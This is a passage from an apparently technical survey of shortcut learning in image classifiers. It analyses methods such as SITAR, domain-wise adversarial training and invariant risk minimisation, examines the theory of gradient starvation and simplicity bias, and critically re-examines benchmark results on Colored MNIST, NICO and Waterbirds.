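The slope term is the squared rate at which the outputs change with latent j, and the curvature term depends on how that rate changes. The penalty is weighted by the squared correlation, so a latent with a correlation of 0.72 gets a penalty about 52 times as heavy as one with a correlation of 0.1. Because the noise averages to zero, its effect on the average loss starts at order α², whereas a worst-case perturbation raises the loss in proportion to ε.

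Random noise also has no threshold at which the spurious feature's weight becomes zero. In the example with β = 1 and p = 0.9, Gaussian noise on the spurious feature lowers its weight from 1.10 to 0.95 at a standard deviation of 0.4, to 0.52 at 1 and to 0.18 at 2, while a worst-case perturbation of 0.8 removes the weight entirely.

On Colored MNIST, where a digit-only classifier can reach 75%, SITAR's accuracy barely depended on the strength of the shortcut:

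| Training images whose colour matches the label | Standard, same link | Standard, reversed link | SITAR, same link | SITAR, reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| 70% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 70.2% |
| 90% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70.8% | 70.3% |

The last row is the most impressive. Two rival methods that give extra weight to examples the shortcut gets wrong also scored 0% there, because the training data contain no such examples. In the first row, where there is no shortcut to remove, SITAR loses about five points.

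In the ablations, accuracy on the reversed data was about 10% without noise and rose to between 65% and 70% as the targeted noise increased. Accuracy did not improve when every latent received the same amount of noise, so the targeting is essential. It also stayed at about 10% when the autoencoder's separation penalty was too weak, because the colour information was then scattered over many latents.

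Removing the consistency term reduced the method's performance to the level of standard training, even though the noise remained. The theorem suggests this is because the noisy prediction loss penalises slopes only in proportion to its own curvature, which shrinks as the classifier grows more confident. In a two-class problem at 90% confidence, that penalty is less than a tenth of the one from the consistency term.

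The evidence from real images is weaker. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue slides from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours in slides from two hospitals not in the training data. SITAR reached 83.3% and standard training 81.6%, but SITAR's standard deviation across runs was 2.1 points. The change of hospitals is also mainly a diversity shift, so even a clear gain would be little evidence about shortcuts.

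Waterbirds is a more direct test. Pal and colleagues trained on raw pixels, using only images in which the background matched the bird. SITAR raised accuracy on the worst group from 23.9% to 31.0%, which is still far below the 50% expected by chance with two classes.

With features from a pretrained network and the usual training set, which includes some birds on mismatched backgrounds, SITAR reached 87.3% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 72.6% for standard training. SITAR doesn't use background labels during training, but in these experiments Pal and colleagues needed them to choose among models by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

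### Choosing the directions

All of these methods need a way to tell which directions are spurious. Anchor regression uses recorded domains, and SITAR relies on the assumption that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do. That assumption fails in the threshold example, where the core feature's correlation with the label is 1 and the shortcut's is 0.8.

The relative amount of noise on the two features can determine which one the classifier relies on more. In this example, β = 1 and p = 0.9 again, and the model is trained with noise but without the consistency term. If both features get noise with a standard deviation of 2, the best weights are 0.25 on the core feature and 0.18 on the shortcut, and the classifier is always right on clean data. If the noise follows the correlations instead, with standard deviations of 2 on the core feature and 1.6 on the shortcut,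 the weights are 0.25 and 0.27. The shortcut now outweighs the core feature, and the classifier gets every misleading example wrong.

In the 70% row of the Colored MNIST table, the digit is also the better predictor overall, with a correlation of 0.5 against 0.4 for colour, yet SITAR worked. This is probably because colour fits into one latent, while the shape of a digit is spread over several, none of which correlates strongly alone. So the rule's effect depends on how the encoder divides up the image. A good pretrained network might well have a single latent that separates waterbirds from landbirds more than 95% of the time. In a balanced dataset with 95% matching backgrounds, that latent would get more noise than the background.

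Entangled features cause a different problem, even when the shortcut's direction is known exactly. If the core feature's direction is not perpendicular to the shortcut's, a classifier that ignores the shortcut's direction can use only the part of the core signal that is perpendicular to it. That part is 87% of the signal when the two directions are 60 degrees apart, and 50% when they are 30 degrees apart. This may explain the low scores on raw Waterbirds images, which Pal and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of separating the background from the rest of the image.

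Tramèr and colleagues recommend using prior knowledge to remedy overly robust features. If people know that a feature should not matter, they can randomise it in the training data. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training on MNIST, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. Networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network, so the rotations and shifts only partly made up for letting the adversary change every pixel.

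Labels for the shortcut are a more direct source. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, assume that each training image is labeled with its background. They reweight the images so that bird and background become independent. With balanced classes and 95% matching backgrounds, each mismatched image counts 19 times as much as a matched one. They also add a penalty that makes the model's internal features similar for both backgrounds. In a linear model, the penalty limits the weight along one direction, the difference between the average land-background image and the average water-background image.

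The background labels supply the direction that SITAR has to estimate without them. But reweighting works only if every combination of bird and background occurs in the training data. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, the two averages differ in the bird as well as the background, and the background labels add no information beyond the bird labels.

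## One perturbation per example or one per training domain

Many datasets record where each image came from, even if nobody has labelled their shortcuts. Xin and colleagues use this information in *domain-wise adversarial training* (DAT), which computes one perturbation for each training domain and adds it to every image from that domain. They argue that a shared perturbation captures features the images share, such as grass or snow, and so weakens the model's reliance on those features.

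### What a shared perturbation can capture

Photographs of cats on grass have similar backgrounds, but the cats differ in position, pose and coat. An adversary that perturbs each image separately can attack both the grass and the cat. A shared perturbation has to raise the average loss over all the images, and a change that damages a cat in one position raises that average very little. Xin and colleagues also cite a finding by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that *universal perturbations*, which apply the same change to every image, lie in a low-dimensional space. They take this to mean that such perturbations fit the statistics of backgrounds.

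A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the loss gradient for each of 100 images has a background part of size 1, which points the same way in every image, and an object part of size 3, which is perpendicular to the background part and to every other image's object part. Under an ℓ2 budget, if each image has its own perturbation, the object part accounts for 90% of the perturbation's squared norm. A shared perturbation follows the average gradient, where the background part is still 1 but the object part shrinks to 3/√100 = 0.3, so the object part accounts for only 8% of the squared norm.

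The example assumes the background gradients all point the same way, but gradients from two classes in the same domain can point in opposite directions. Making a scene less grassy hurts the prediction "cow" and helps the prediction "camel". In the previous section's threshold example, with two equally common classes, perturbing each training example separately multiplies the average loss by e^b, where b is ε times the dual norm of the weights. A shared perturbation multiplies it by ½(e^b + e^(−b)). For b = 0.1, the loss rises by 10.5% with separate perturbations and by 0.5% with a shared one.

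Both factors depend on the weights only through the dual norm. The best weights under a shared perturbation are therefore also the best under separate perturbations with a smaller budget. In this linear model, sharing makes the adversary weaker but doesn't direct it towards the shortcut. If a shared perturbation targets the shortcut better than separate ones do, that has to come from how a network's gradients vary between images.

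### Invariant risk minimisation

Xin and colleagues support their method by linking it to *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which also uses domains to find shortcuts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of cow photographs from two countries, where 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in the other stand on green pasture. The link between cow and pasture varies between countries, which suggests that it is spurious, while the link between a cow's shape and the label stays the same.

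IRM looks for a representation Φ, meaning the features that a network computes from its input, on which one classifier w is the best possible in every domain at once:

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w also minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each domain e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in domain e. This problem is hard to solve because each domain adds its own minimisation, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty. It multiplies the network's output f by a number s and measures how the loss would change if s moved away from 1:

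min over f of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(f) + λ · (dRᵉ(s·f)/ds at s = 1)² ]

In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label in 80% of images in the first training domain and 90% in the second. The best colour-only classifier on the pooled data has scores of ±1.73, or 85% confidence. It is overconfident in the first domain and underconfident in the second, so the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, and each domain contributes a squared penalty of 0.0075. The best digit-only classifier has scores of ±1.10, or 75% confidence, which matches its accuracy in both domains, so its penalty is zero. Because the colour classifier has the lower loss, λ must exceed about 19 for the digit classifier to achieve a lower value of the full objective.

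In the original experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the test domain, where the colours were reversed. That was far higher than the accuracy of standard training and not far below the 73.0% of a model trained on greyscale images.

### How the two penalties are related

For small budgets, ordinary adversarial training adds ε times the average size of the per-example gradients to the loss. With a shared perturbation δ, the average loss in a domain rises by about E[g]·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to an input. The largest possible increase is ε times the norm of that average gradient:

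sample-wise penalty = ε · E‖g‖

domain-wise penalty = ε · ‖E[g]‖

The second is never larger than the first, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. For a piecewise linear network, Xin and colleagues show that the IRMv1 penalty also contains a domain average of gradients:

IRM penalty = ( E[g·x + bias term] )²

Their proposition therefore describes the IRM penalty as the square of a reweighted version of the domain-wise penalty. But the weight is the input x, which can be positive or negative, so one penalty can be zero when the other isn't.

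This happens with the colour-only classifier. If red is coded as 1 and green as −1, and both labels are equally common, the gradients for the two labels cancel and the domain-wise penalty is zero in both domains. IRM multiplies each gradient by the colour code before averaging, which prevents the cancellation and gives a penalty of 0.0075. To first order, DAT therefore does not penalise the colour shortcut, which IRM was designed to remove.

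Xin and colleagues also prove a closer match for domains that contain a single example. If the perturbation is the input multiplied by ±ε, the squared adversarial term equals ε² times the IRM penalty, apart from the bias term. However, that perturbation only makes the image brighter or darker, and it is usually not the worst one within the budget. It is also impossible to tell from one example per domain whether a correlation is stable. The results show that the two penalties have a similar form, but not that DAT learns invariant features.

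### Three ways to build the perturbation

DAT stores one perturbation for each domain, starting from random values, and repeats these steps for each domain in turn:

1. Draw a batch of images from the domain.
2. Move the domain's stored perturbation one gradient step in the direction that raises the batch's average loss.
3. If the perturbation exceeds the budget, project it back to the allowed region.
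4. Add it to every image in the batch.
5. Update the network to lower its loss on the perturbed images.

The perturbation carries over from one batch to the next, so it gradually reflects the whole domain. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy tended to rise with batch size. This fits the idea that a better estimate of the domain's average gradient helps.

Wang, Wang and colleagues propose two variants. *Multiple-perturbation adversarial training* (MAT) keeps k perturbations per domain, each within the budget, and learns weights that sum to one. It then adds the same weighted average to every image in the domain. *Low-rank decomposed adversarial training* (LDAT) uses one perturbation per domain but writes each colour channel as a product of two thin matrices:

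δ = AB, where A is N × l and B is l × N

For a 224 × 224 image and l = 10, this takes 4,480 numbers per channel instead of 50,176. The product can represent a uniform tint or broad stripes but not arbitrary detail. Wang, Wang and colleagues expect this to suit backgrounds with recurring parts, such as grassland and snow.

MAT is presented as more flexible than DAT, but the two methods have the same min-max problem. MAT takes a weighted average of k perturbations, and if each is within the budget, their average is too, so DAT could also use it. MAT can also produce any perturbation available to DAT by setting all k perturbations equal to it. Any difference in results must therefore come from the training process, tuning, or chance.

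### A theorem about reliance

Wang, Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why shared perturbations help. It concerns a linear classifier on the data from the threshold example, where the spurious feature has size β and agrees with the label y with probability p. Reliance is the spurious feature's contribution to the score divided by the core feature's. Nagarajan and colleagues had shown that, under standard training stopped at time t, reliance is at least a constant times:

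ln[ (c + p) / (c + √(p(1 − p))) ] / (M ln(t + 1))

Here c is a positive constant and M is a margin. This lower bound rises with p, so a stronger correlation guarantees more reliance. Wang, Wang and colleagues derive a similar bound for a shared perturbation δ and give a condition under which it no longer rises steadily with p. They conclude that domain-wise training reduces dependence on spurious features.

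That conclusion does not follow, because a lower bound only limits how small reliance can be. If the bound falls from 0.3 to 0.1, actual reliance could still rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Showing that reliance falls would require an upper bound or an exact solution.

The condition itself is also a problem. With η = δy/(2β), it reads:

2ηc₁ + c₂ + 3/4 + 3η/2 < 0

The theorem describes η as close to zero and the constants c₁ and c₂ as positive, but near η = 0 the left side is positive, so the condition fails. Working through the definitions of c₁ and c₂ shows that it requires η below about −0.4. The perturbation must then move the spurious feature against the label by more than about 0.8β. Because both classes share the perturbation, it moves the other class's feature by the same amount towards its label. There η is positive and the condition fails again, so it cannot hold for both classes in a domain.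 (The last two terms should be 1/2 + η, but correcting them changes none of this.)

### Results on Colored MNIST

Xin and colleagues report test accuracy, averaged over three domains, of 68.4% for DAT, 57.9% for sample-wise adversarial training, 58.5% for standard training and 70.2% for IRM. Wang, Wang and colleagues report 65.4% for MAT, 52.5% for LDAT and 28.1% for standard training.

Xin and colleagues tested on each of the three domains in turn, training on the other two, while Wang, Wang and colleagues tested on only one biased domain. On the domain with reversed colours, the standard models in the two papers scored similarly, with 30.0% in the DAT comparison and 28.1% in the MAT paper. DAT's score on that domain, 47.5%, is therefore the one to compare with MAT's 65.4%.

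Neither paper's setup matches the original IRM experiment, because both base their tests on the DomainBed benchmark suite. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that DomainBed uses completely different settings for Colored MNIST.

A bigger concern is how the researchers chose the final models. For the main Colored MNIST results, both papers picked hyperparameters, such as the budget and learning rate, using data from the test domain. Xin and colleagues also report what happens when the choice uses only the training domains:

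| Method | Data used to choose the model | Test domain: colour wrong in 10% | Wrong in 20% | Wrong in 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | training domains | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| DAT | training domains | 72.4% | 73.7% | 10.2% | 52.1% |
| Standard | test domain | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| DAT | test domain | 78.5% | 79.3% | 47.5% | 68.4% |

DAT's advantage disappears without data from the test domain. Its models then score 10.2% on the reversed domain, about what a classifier that uses only colour would get.

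The best DAT models also used colour. A digit-only classifier can reach at most 75% in any of these domains, so scores of 78.5% and 79.3% mean that the models used colour where it helped. The 47.5% on the reversed domain is slightly worse than guessing. DAT can produce models that depend less on colour, but finding them requires knowing how the colours will change.

The budgets were also far outside the range where the link to IRM applies. The search for DAT covered ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 100, although two 28 × 28 images with two colour channels can differ by at most about 40. A shared perturbation near the top of that range could overwrite the colour of every image.

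Using a separate perturbation for each domain did matter. With the same range of budgets, a single perturbation for all the training data averaged 58.7%, no better than standard training. Combining the votes of models that were each trained on one domain gave 58.2%.

MAT's 65.4% accuracy is very uncertain. Its standard error over three runs is 8.1 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points between runs. With 200 perturbations per domain instead of 5 to 20, accuracy fell to 34.9 ± 20.2%, and with 1,000 it fell to 23.4 ± 10.8%.

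Wang, Wang and colleagues take this drop as evidence for keeping the perturbations simple, but it more likely occurred because the adversary became weaker. If the weights are equal, the average of k perturbations moves k times more slowly at a given step size, and the random starting values largely cancel. Consistent with this, accuracy with many perturbations is close to the 28.1% of standard training.

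LDAT's accuracy also fell, from 24.9% at l = 200 to 10.3% at l = 1,000. But a 28 × 28 matrix cannot have a rank above 28, so all of these settings allow the same perturbations. Something other than rank must have caused the further drop.

### Results on photographs and other images

The gains are much smaller on natural images. The table also includes Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different locations), OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles), and VLCS (four photo collections combined). NICO is the main test of shortcuts here, since PACS and Terra Incognita mostly test unfamiliar styles and places.

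| Paper and method | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita | OfficeHome | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT paper: standard | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 42.6 ± 0.9 | – | – |
| DAT paper: sample-wise | 70.5 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 0.2 | 42.6 ± 0.3 | – | – |
| DAT paper: IRM | 73.3 ± 2.1 | 81.1 ± 0.3 | 42.0 ± 1.8 | – | – |
| DAT paper: DAT | 72.6 ± 1.7 | 82.0 ± 0.1 | 42.7 ± 0.7 | – | – |
| MAT paper: standard | 73.2 ± 1.9 | 81.7 ± 0.3 | – | 62.1 ± 0.1 | 74.4 ± 1.0 |
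| MAT paper: sample-wise | 69.7 ± 1.6 | 82.6 ± 0.4 | – | 62.1 ± 0.3 | 76.2 ± 0.3 |
| MAT paper: MAT | 74.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3 ± 0.5 | – | 64.5 ± 2.1 | 74.6 ± 0.8 |
| MAT paper: LDAT | 74.4 ± 1.6 | 82.6 ± 0.5 | – | 61.0 ± 0.9 | 75.3 ± 0.3 |

DAT, MAT and LDAT beat standard training on NICO by 0.5 to 1.2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in either of the scores being compared. MAT gains about one point on average across the four image datasets in its paper, and more than half of that comes from OfficeHome.

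The difference from sample-wise training is larger. On NICO, sample-wise training did worse than standard training in both papers, while all three domain-wise methods did slightly better. This suggests that sharing a perturbation avoids some of the harm that separate perturbations cause when a context is correlated with the label.

Even this comparison is not entirely fair in the DAT paper. On NICO, Xin and colleagues searched ℓ2 budgets of 0.01 to 0.1 for DAT but 0.1 to 1 for sample-wise training. When DAT used budgets of 0.1 to 1, it reached 66.6% to 71.2% accuracy, depending on the step size, compared with 70.5% for sample-wise training. DAT's reported 72.6% is the best test accuracy among nine combinations of budget and step-size ranges. The MAT paper's comparison is fairer because all its adversarial methods had a budget of 0.1 on natural images.

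A perturbation with a budget that small seems unlikely to cover up grass or snow. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than a tenth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital photograph.

In the DAT paper, accuracy on NICO fell to between 64.6% and 67.9% for perturbation budgets of 1 to 10, although larger budgets should help if the perturbation mainly attacks the background. Xin and colleagues attribute the drop to damage to the core features. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that domain-wise training kept its accuracy on NICO under larger perturbations, while sample-wise training declined sharply. The two papers' results therefore suggest different conclusions about how well a shared perturbation preserves the object.

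Xin and colleagues tested background reliance more directly with the ImageNet-9 variants. They trained on 4,185 images with matching backgrounds (Mixed-Same) and tested on 4,185 with random ones (Mixed-Rand). DAT scored 72.6% and standard training 71.9%. The difference of 0.7 points, or about 29 images, is about the same as the sampling error for a single accuracy on a test set of this size. Without accuracies on new images with matching backgrounds, it is also unclear whether the gain came from less reliance on the background or from better recognition in general. Because there was only one training domain, the experiment tested a universal perturbation and not the use of separate domains.

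Both papers also show heatmaps in which models trained with their methods focus more on the object than models trained with standard or sample-wise training. A few selected images can illustrate the intended effect but don't measure how often it occurs.

### Domain labels and later work

DAT, MAT and LDAT need a domain label for each training image to use separate perturbations. When Xin and colleagues trained on one domain at a time, DAT averaged 46.0% on Colored MNIST, compared with 45.8% for standard training, and 64.4% on NICO, compared with 63.2%. The gain was larger when models trained on MNIST were tested on four other digit collections (52.1% against 49.3%), but those collections mainly test changes in style.

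No one appears to have independently replicated DAT, MAT or LDAT. A replication would be useful because the results depend so much on tuning. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that when DomainBed ran the same tests on 14 algorithms, most of the gains reported earlier turned out to come from inconsistent evaluation. When Xin and colleagues ran DAT on six DomainBed datasets, it averaged 71.2%. They compared this with DomainBed's published results, which average 70.9% for standard training and 70.6% for IRM.

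Several later papers try to improve IRM instead. The closest to adversarial training is *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), in which an adversary strengthens the invariance penalty while the network learns to reduce the total loss. It reports improvements on most of its tasks.

IRM has weaknesses that a better adversary may not fix. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) describes how IRMv1 can overfit its penalty when there are few training domains, as in Colored MNIST, so that the network appears invariant in those domains but not in new ones. *DivIL* (2025) warns that a strong penalty can instead make the model discard useful core features along with the shortcuts. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) found no consistent improvement from IRM and similar methods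 in tests on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome that kept the pretrained network fixed.

There also have to be enough domains, and the shortcuts have to vary between them. For linear models, the guarantee in *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires more than d − r + d/r domains, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation. With 100 inputs and a rank of 50, that is more than 52 domains, although two were enough in the Colored MNIST experiment. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) adds that even large differences between domains can leave some spurious directions almost unchanged. For example, if the proportion of cows on grass varies between countries but cows are photographed in the same light everywhere, comparing the countries won't reveal that the lighting is a shortcut.

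## What small neural networks learn, and in what order

What a trained model relies on depends on the training process as well as the loss function. Gradient descent starts from small weights, follows the slope of the loss and stops after a limited time, so it can end far from the weights that would minimise the loss.

In the threshold example, where the features are of equal size and the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the loss is lowest with a shortcut weight of 1.10. A classifier with that shortcut weight and a core weight of 1 gets every misleading example wrong. A classifier trained by gradient descent from zero gets those examples right when its core weight reaches 1, because its shortcut weight is only 0.63 at that point. With unlimited training, the shortcut's share of the score would shrink to zero.

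### Why a redundant shortcut keeps its weight

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers use a shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. In the example above, the *max-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example, ignores the shortcut. Gradient descent on the exponential loss approaches this classifier, but very slowly. If the shortcut agrees with the label with probability p, the weights after training time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) satisfy:

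core weight + shortcut weight = ln(1 + 2pt)

core weight − shortcut weight = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The first line is the margin on majority examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and the second is the margin on minority examples. The shortcut weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), while the core weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically. The table shows the ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight, calculated from these equations.

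| p | t = 10 | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

The network comes to rely on the shortcut in the first training steps. All examples then have about the same loss, so the update follows each feature's average correlation with the label, which is 1 for the core feature and 2p − 1 for the shortcut. Minority examples later reduce the shortcut's weight relative to the core weight, but only slowly, because every gradient is small by then.

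For more general data, in which the core features have the same distribution in both groups, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to the core's, is at most a constant times:

ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(t + 1)

They also proved the lower bound that the theorem on domain-wise training later adapted. Both bounds fall as 1/ln t and rise with p.

To test this in networks, researchers built a dataset with equal numbers of majority and minority images, then copied the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying adds no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Yet a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 both became more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

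A second mechanism affects even the max-margin classifier. Larger datasets contain more hard examples, so separating the classes by the core features alone takes larger weights. The minority group is small, so smaller core weights are enough to separate it. A classifier can use the shortcut for the majority and keep its core weights just large enough for the minority.

Suppose the hardest majority example has a core value of 1, the hardest minority example has a core value of 3, and the shortcut is ±1. A classifier that uses only the core feature has its boundary at a distance of 1 from the nearest example. Weighting both features equally increases that distance to 1.41. More training does not remove the shortcut here, and a classifier must use the shortcut to withstand an ℓ2 perturbation larger than 1.

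### Simplicity bias

Linear models cannot show what happens when the core feature needs a more complicated decision boundary than the shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to classify the data using that feature alone. In a *linear* feature, one class has positive values and the other has negative values. In a *slab* feature, the classes occupy alternating intervals, so a five-slab feature needs four pieces.

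Networks trained on data with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each sufficient for perfect accuracy, used only the linear one. Randomising the linear feature reduced performance to chance, while randomising all the slabs had no effect. The result was the same with 249 complex features, and with different optimisers, activation functions and amounts of weight decay. The networks did learn the slabs when the linear feature was absent.

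Networks relied on the simpler feature even when it was less accurate. When noise limited the linear feature to 95% accuracy but the seven-slab features remained perfectly predictive, networks still scored only about 95% on test data, despite a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The data have a linear feature, a three-slab feature and many noise features. After a constant number of large-batch steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab, where d is the number of inputs. This holds even if the slab separates the classes by a much wider gap than the linear feature does.

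In one image test, each input was either a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. A network could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone, but on the joined images, four standard architectures used the digit and ignored the photograph.

In these datasets, the simple feature is almost or entirely sufficient to predict the label, which is rarely true of backgrounds in ordinary photographs. The datasets show how strong the preference for simple features can be, but not how often it determines the outcome in practice.

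### How one feature starves another

*Gradient starvation* explains why a network may never learn the second feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general definition, in which feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j.

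Under cross-entropy loss, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. So once the network uses a quickly learned feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, that example contributes almost nothing to learning any other feature.

The paper proves that, in a wide network approximated as linear in its parameters, starvation occurs when two features of unequal strength appear in the same examples. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate two curved classes. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, the network separated them by the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, dropout and weight decay did not get the network to use the vertical coordinate.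 Penalising large outputs instead of large weights did, because it kept the horizontal coordinate from making the network so confident.

An adversary could reduce gradient starvation by keeping margins small. Suppose a shortcut alone gives an example a margin of 5. If the shortcut's size is 1, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8 reduces the margin to 1, and the example's weight in the gradient rises 40-fold. If the shortcut's size is 3, the margin falls only to 3.7 and the weight rises about fourfold. The extra gradient helps the model learn the core feature only if the attack leaves that feature usable.

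### A shortcut in the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a two-layer network through all of training without treating it as linear. Each input has d coordinates, all ±1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, so it is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they match. Neither coordinate alone carries information about the label. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability 1 − λ. The remaining coordinates are noise.

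The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a batch of examples. The main theorem concerns very strong shortcuts, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. After about log(d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate, accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples as d grows. Without the shortcut, the same number of steps would be enough to learn XOR.

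Training goes through three phases:

- **Alignment.** In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight.
- **Rapid growth.** The shortcut's weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but they start with a push that is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 for 10,000 coordinates.
- **Suppression.** For most of training, the shortcut grows more slowly because the majority examples already have large margins. Those margins also suppress the gradient for XOR, as in gradient starvation.

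The minority examples can eventually change this if there are enough of them. In the last phase, each step changes the shortcut's weight w by approximately:

η · w · (1 − λ − ψ(γ))

Here γ is the average size of the margin the shortcut produces, and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). The shortcut's weight stops growing at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1. Above that level the weight shrinks, and XOR may grow.

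LaBonte and Muthukumar solved an idealised version with one neuron. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the shortcut after a training time of about 13 for λ = 0.1, 59 for λ = 0.01 and 404 for λ = 0.001. In simulations of the full network with weaker shortcuts, some neurons learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. The network then classified both groups correctly but never fully unlearned the shortcut.

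The analysis covers only standard training, so what follows about adversarial training is an inference. An ideal XOR classifier and a shortcut-only classifier both have boundaries at distance 1 from the data, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For perturbation budgets below 1, the adversarial loss can therefore favour the XOR classifier, which is always right. But the early gradient still favours the shortcut unless the adversary can cancel the shortcut's average correlation with the label. By the threshold rule for linear models, that requires an ℓ∞ budget of 1 − 2λ, or 0.98 for λ = 0.01. A budget that large almost erases the XOR coordinates too, so a moderate adversary would probably slow the learning of the shortcut without changing the order of learning.

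### The optimiser's settings

Training settings unrelated to an adversary can also change how much a model relies on shortcuts. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that a network trained on Colored MNIST learned the colour early and the digit later. Smaller batches reduced its bias towards colour. Their theory, which assumes separate subnetworks for the two features, also predicts that full-batch gradient descent favours the shortcut and small batches favour the core feature.

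Gaussian noise on the inputs increased the bias, even though it carried no information about the label. SITAR's noise had the opposite effect because it targeted the suspected shortcut. Untargeted noise may damage a digit's shape more than its colour.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that larger learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts across several datasets and architectures. Researchers who change the learning rate or batch size along with the adversary can therefore mistake the effect of those settings for the effect of the adversary.

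### What an adversary changes during training

An adversary acts on the first steps as well as on the final solution. In the threshold example with a shortcut of size β, an ℓ∞ adversary changes the initial push on the two weights, once they have the right sign, to:

core: 1 − ε

shortcut: (2p − 1)β − ε

With p = 0.9 and β = 1, the shortcut's weight grows 0.8 times as fast as the core weight in standard training, 0.67 times as fast at ε = 0.4, and not at all at ε = 0.8. The adversary blocks the step in which gradient descent normally learns the correlation. With β = 3, the attack instead raises the ratio of shortcut growth to core growth, from 2.4 in standard training to 3.3 at ε = 0.4, because it slows the core weight's growth by a larger fraction than the shortcut's.

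Late in training, the adversary affects how fast the classifier approaches its limit. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang et al., 2019) proved that ℓ2 adversarial training converges to the max-margin classifier, as standard training does, and can do so much faster. With other norms, it converges to the classifier with the largest margin after the worst perturbation.

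In the four-point example, a fixed ℓ2 budget ε below 1 eventually makes the core weight grow 1/(1 − ε) times as fast, while the shortcut's weight approaches the same limit as before. A budget of 0.5 therefore halves the shortcut's relative weight late in training. This faster convergence helps only if the max-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight. In the example with hard majority examples and easier minority ones, it leads to equal weights on both features.

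*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes a different change. In its model, each input combines a few features from a large dictionary. Standard training gives each neuron a useful feature plus a faint mixture of many others. The mixture has little effect on clean data because few of its features are present in any one input, but an adversary can activate all of them at once. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training removes these mixtures in a two-layer network.

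For example, suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main feature and 0.02 on each of 10,000 others, all perpendicular to one another. The mixture of small weights has a length of 2, so an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 along it moves the neuron's input by 1, as much as the main feature does. Once training has removed the mixture, a perturbation of the same size can move the input by at most 0.5.

Purification makes neurons depend on fewer features, but it does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. A neuron that responds only to water in the background is as purified as one that responds only to a bird's bill.

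### Two experiments on the same joined images

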